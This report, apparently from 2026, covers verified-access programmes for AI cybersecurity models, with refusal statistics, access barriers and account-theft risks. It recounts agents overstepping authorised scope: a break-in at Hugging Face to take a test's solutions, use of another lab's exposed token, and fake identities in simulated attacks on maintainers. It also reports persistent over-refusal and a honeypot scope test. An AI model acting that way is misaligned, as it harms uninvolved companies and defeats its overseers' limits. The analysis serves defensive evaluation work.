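| Access | Who can get it | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|
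| Standard | Ordinary customers | General models with their usual safeguards |
| Daybreak Blue | Approved individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals on some general models, such as GPT-6 Sol |
| Daybreak Red | Approved organisations | Fewer refusals on more general models, including Astra, and use of GPT-5.6-Cyber |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Red organisations with separate approval | GPT-6 Cyber |

*Main access levels in OpenAI's Daybreak programme.*

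An individual who applies for Blue must be at least 18, have a paid plan, pass an identity check and register a physical security key, a small device needed to sign in. The account then no longer accepts passwords or codes sent by email or text message. OpenAI may ask an organisation about its security expertise and the work it plans to do. OpenAI also considers how much an applicant could strengthen security more widely. Buying a contract does not guarantee approval.

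Approved users may work only on systems they own or have explicit permission to test, and they may not pass the access on to their customers. OpenAI continues to monitor approved users, and some safeguards apply even under Red. API requests to GPT-6 Cyber must come from approved network addresses.

Approval has no effect until someone turns Daybreak on. An administrator enables it for particular staff or projects, and in OpenAI's coding app the user then has to turn it on before making a request. This limits how much work runs with weaker guardrails, but it is also another reason defenders get different answers to the same request, since anyone who forgets to turn it on gets the standard refusals.

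Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol but not on the newer GPT-6.1 Sol or GPT-6.2 Sol, presumably because OpenAI is more cautious with its stronger models. A Blue customer who upgrades to either one therefore loses the reduction in refusals.

### Anthropic's Glasswing and Cyber Verification Program

In April 2026, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, under which it gave Mythos Preview to organisations it had selected, such as Cloudflare, so that they could secure their own software. In October it merged Glasswing into a larger Cyber Verification Program with three access tiers, as Riley (2026) recounts in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*. Organisations now apply for Mythos 5.2 through this programme.

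Pogorelec reports that Anthropic also lets companies with an Enterprise subscription use Mythos 5.2 without joining the programme. They use it through Claude Security, which scans code for vulnerabilities, watches for changes and tracks whether anyone has fixed the flaws. The product limits what customers can do with the model, so Anthropic may not need to know as much about them. A dishonest subscriber could still scan stolen code, but would presumably find it harder to get a working exploit than with open access to Mythos.

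Defenders have good reason to want Mythos. An unnamed security firm told Anthropic that every other leading model it tested had missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos found. Brian Grinstead of Mozilla said Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the discovery results of Mythos 5.1.

Google took a similar approach in September, when it offered Gemini 4 Argon to vetted defenders first.

### The same requests under different tiers

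In August, OpenAI measured how often its models responded to a set of advanced requests, including some for chained exploits and ways to bypass login checks.

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

*Results of OpenAI's August test of advanced security requests.*

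Blue access removed the outer filters from Sol, but the model still failed to complete 98% of the requests. For work this advanced, approving the user does almost nothing unless the developer also trains a model to accept the work. Even a specialised model can fall well short, as GPT-5.5-Cyber did, and security researchers had complained to OpenAI about its persistent refusals.

Blue access made a much larger difference in OpenAI's September tests, where it let Astra complete most ordinary exploit requests. However, most Blue customers may not get that result, since OpenAI's help page now lists Astra with standard safeguards under Blue and reduced refusals only under Red. Riley reported in November that OpenAI was extending early Astra access through Blue to more organisations and to individual researchers, so some customers may have had an exception.

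The August test measured willingness, and a request could count as completed without producing a working attack. The specialised model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, had a much smaller advantage in skill. It was better than Sol at turning known flaws into exploits in one test and at judging the severity of new ones. But Sol did better on a harder exploitation task with a limit of 300 turns. Sol also scored higher on finding and reporting vulnerabilities, which OpenAI attributes to GPT-5.6-Cyber's shorter reports.

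The advantage of GPT-6 Cyber over Astra is also uncertain. OpenAI found it better on most security tasks, while Irregular judged the two broadly comparable except on long, multi-step tasks. Neither model succeeded against the fully hardened targets in OpenAI's tests. Still, an early research campaign with GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown vulnerabilities in Firefox that Mozilla rated high severity.

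### Why scope is a separate question

In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a hacking test broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI said the agents chained flaws in both companies' systems to take the test's solutions from Hugging Face's database.

The agents' assignment was legitimate, so refusing harmful requests would not have prevented this. The agents went wrong by attacking systems outside their authorised scope, which defines which systems an agent may touch and what it may do to them. A penetration tester agrees a scope with the client before starting work.

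A model can decide whether to help when it first reads the task, but it has to stay within scope every time it runs a command. Suppose a shop hires a tester to examine its website, and the tester's agent finds a password for the shop's payment processor. Using the password might take the same command as a permitted login, but it would be a break-in at a company that never agreed to the test.

Staying within authorised targets matters more under verified access. A model that refuses most offensive work rarely gets far enough to attack the wrong system, but GPT-5.6-Cyber accepts nearly all of it. The identity check does not prevent such attacks, because an honest, approved tester's agent can still stray from its authorised targets.

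Sometimes the scope is unclear. OpenAI describes a test by AISI in which agents had to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden "flag" to prove they had succeeded. The agents had internet access, but nobody had told them explicitly how they could use it. GPT-5.6 Sol took two unsanctioned actions while looking for a way in. In one, it used a GitHub access token that another lab's agent had left exposed.

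AISI said the missing instruction may have contributed. That seems fair, but a careful human tester would probably have asked before using someone else's token. An operator cannot list every system an agent should leave alone, so the agent has to treat any system not on the permitted list as forbidden.

OpenAI recommends that customers specify the permitted systems and actions, then enforce those limits through the agent's permissions. It also encourages Daybreak customers to turn off "full-access" mode in its coding tool and use a mode that reviews risky actions before they run.

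### The scope test for GPT-6 Cyber

*GPT‑6 Cyber*, OpenAI's November launch announcement, describes the model as trained to stay within the scope that researchers set. Riley describes ExploitGym Honeypot, which OpenAI built to test this. The model gets a difficult assignment in an environment that also contains supporting services with deliberately weak security. A model that is stuck may attack these services, and attacking any of them counts as a violation.

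GPT-5.6-Cyber attacked something out of scope in 5.51% of graded runs, compared with 0.07% for GPT-6 Cyber. Neither rate reflects the safety instructions that OpenAI adds at deployment. With those instructions in place, OpenAI observed no violations by GPT-6 Cyber.

Riley doesn't give the number of runs, but there must have been at least 1,334, because one violation in fewer runs would round to 0.08% or more. If there was one violation in 1,400 runs, the 95% upper bound on the true rate would be about 0.34%, a sixteenth of the older model's rate. The improvement on this test is therefore very unlikely to be luck.

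The absence of violations in OpenAI's 1,400 runs is weaker evidence that the instructions helped. If they had no effect and the true violation rate stayed at 0.07%, there would be about a 38% chance of seeing no violations.

A violation rate of 0.07% also matters when a company runs many agents, because the chance of at least one violation over 1,000 independent runs would be about 50%. Real targets may draw fewer violations than the honeypot, but a violation on a live network could harm a company that had nothing to do with the test.

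It is also unclear why the rate fell. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber to respect its scope, but the model is also stronger, and an agent that can solve its assignment directly may not turn to an easier target nearby. Comparing only the runs in which each model got stuck would help separate these explanations. It would also help to know how clearly the assignment ruled out the supporting services, since the AISI case suggests that vague limits can lead to violations.

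The honeypot resembles the Hugging Face break-in, so a good result mainly shows that OpenAI has reduced a kind of failure it already knew about, and the improvement may not carry over to other situations. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. In independent tests, however, Astra created fake identities and attempted simulated attacks on maintainers of open-source software.

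OpenAI added a similar caution to Astra's system card six days after publishing it. It wrote that the absence of observed failures does not show that the model is reliable in every setting, and that readers should also consider the remaining failures, signs that the model recognised when it was being tested, and the limits of monitoring.

### Who gets left out

Granting access by identity favours people who work for established organisations. In August, OpenAI described both Daybreak tiers as available to approved individuals. Its current rules do not let individuals apply for Red, though a few may have it as an exception. An independent researcher who wants to prove that several flaws form a working attack can apply only for Blue, under which Sol completed 2% of advanced requests.

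Small companies can apply for Red, but they may struggle to get it. One thing OpenAI considers is how much an applicant can do for security in general, and a three-person firm that protects only its own website can do little. The firm may also have no security specialist to describe its plans. Anthropic's alternative route through Claude Security requires an Enterprise subscription, so it does not help individuals much either.

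Few figures on verified access are available. CyberMaterial put the number of partners with access to GPT-5.5-Cyber at about 30 in June. Shao (2026) explains in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* that GPT-6 Cyber also started with a small number of approved customers because of fears that it could greatly strengthen attacks in the wrong hands. OpenAI planned to extend access to all Red customers within weeks. Neither its help page nor its August announcement gives the number of applications, approvals or accounts closed for misuse, so outsiders cannot tell from them how often the checks turn away honest defenders.

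OpenAI says most security teams should start with Blue, which covers everyday defensive work. It has also created a separate Red group for defenders of critical infrastructure. Small firms can hire one of its approved partners, which use the restricted models on clients' behalf. Access stays with the partner, and OpenAI may require a defined scope, activity logs and human oversight.

Hiring a partner is reasonable for a company that needs a penetration test once a year. It is much less useful to a volunteer who maintains an open-source program with no budget, or to a researcher who wants to follow up an odd result the same evening.

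Defenders outside the United States, such as a hospital in another country, could also lose access suddenly even after passing every check, because governments can impose their own conditions. In June, the United States barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. OpenAI does not list nationality among the factors for Daybreak, although "risk considerations" could include it.

### Stolen accounts and dishonest insiders

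Verification makes an approved account more valuable to steal. In the earlier example, one approved user in 90,000 was an attacker who had slipped through the checks. If thieves took over one approved account in 10,000, stolen accounts would outnumber those attackers' accounts by nine to one. Stronger checks on applicants would not prevent these thefts, so the developer has to protect the accounts as well.

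Physical security keys are a good defence against stolen passwords, because a remote thief doesn't have the device. They do not protect an API key copied from a company's software, and attackers in several of Anthropic's misuse cases used stolen API keys. With GPT-6 Cyber's list of approved network addresses, a stolen API key should not work from the thief's own network, but a thief who has already broken into the customer's network could still use it.

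An attacker could also use prompt injection to redirect an approved agent, whose requests would still come from the right account and network. OpenAI says Astra resists prompt injection significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol, but some risk remains for an agent with permission to write exploits.

Dishonest employees are harder to stop because they have the right identity, device and network. The customer can limit Daybreak to the staff who need it. OpenAI's monitoring may not distinguish a secret attack on a competitor from an authorised test, but the customer can check its agents' logs against the targets its clients approved in their contracts.

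### Models outside any scheme

Attackers can avoid Daybreak and the Cyber Verification Program by downloading an open-weight model, removing its safety training and running it without monitoring. If that model is good enough for the attack, the verification schemes inconvenience defenders without stopping the attacker.

OpenAI partly accepts this. It expects advanced hacking abilities to spread and argues that there is a "narrowing window" to prepare, so it wants defenders to have the strongest models before attackers use similar ones on a large scale. On this view, verified access is worth having even if it works only for a while, because defenders can use the time to find and fix flaws.

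The argument is sound as long as the restricted models remain clearly better than the open ones, as they seem to be at the hardest exploitation tasks. But it also strengthens the complaint about small firms and independent researchers. A head start helps only the defenders who get access during it and the people whose software they fix. If approvals are slow, an open-source maintainer may get a restricted model only after attackers can download an equally good open one.
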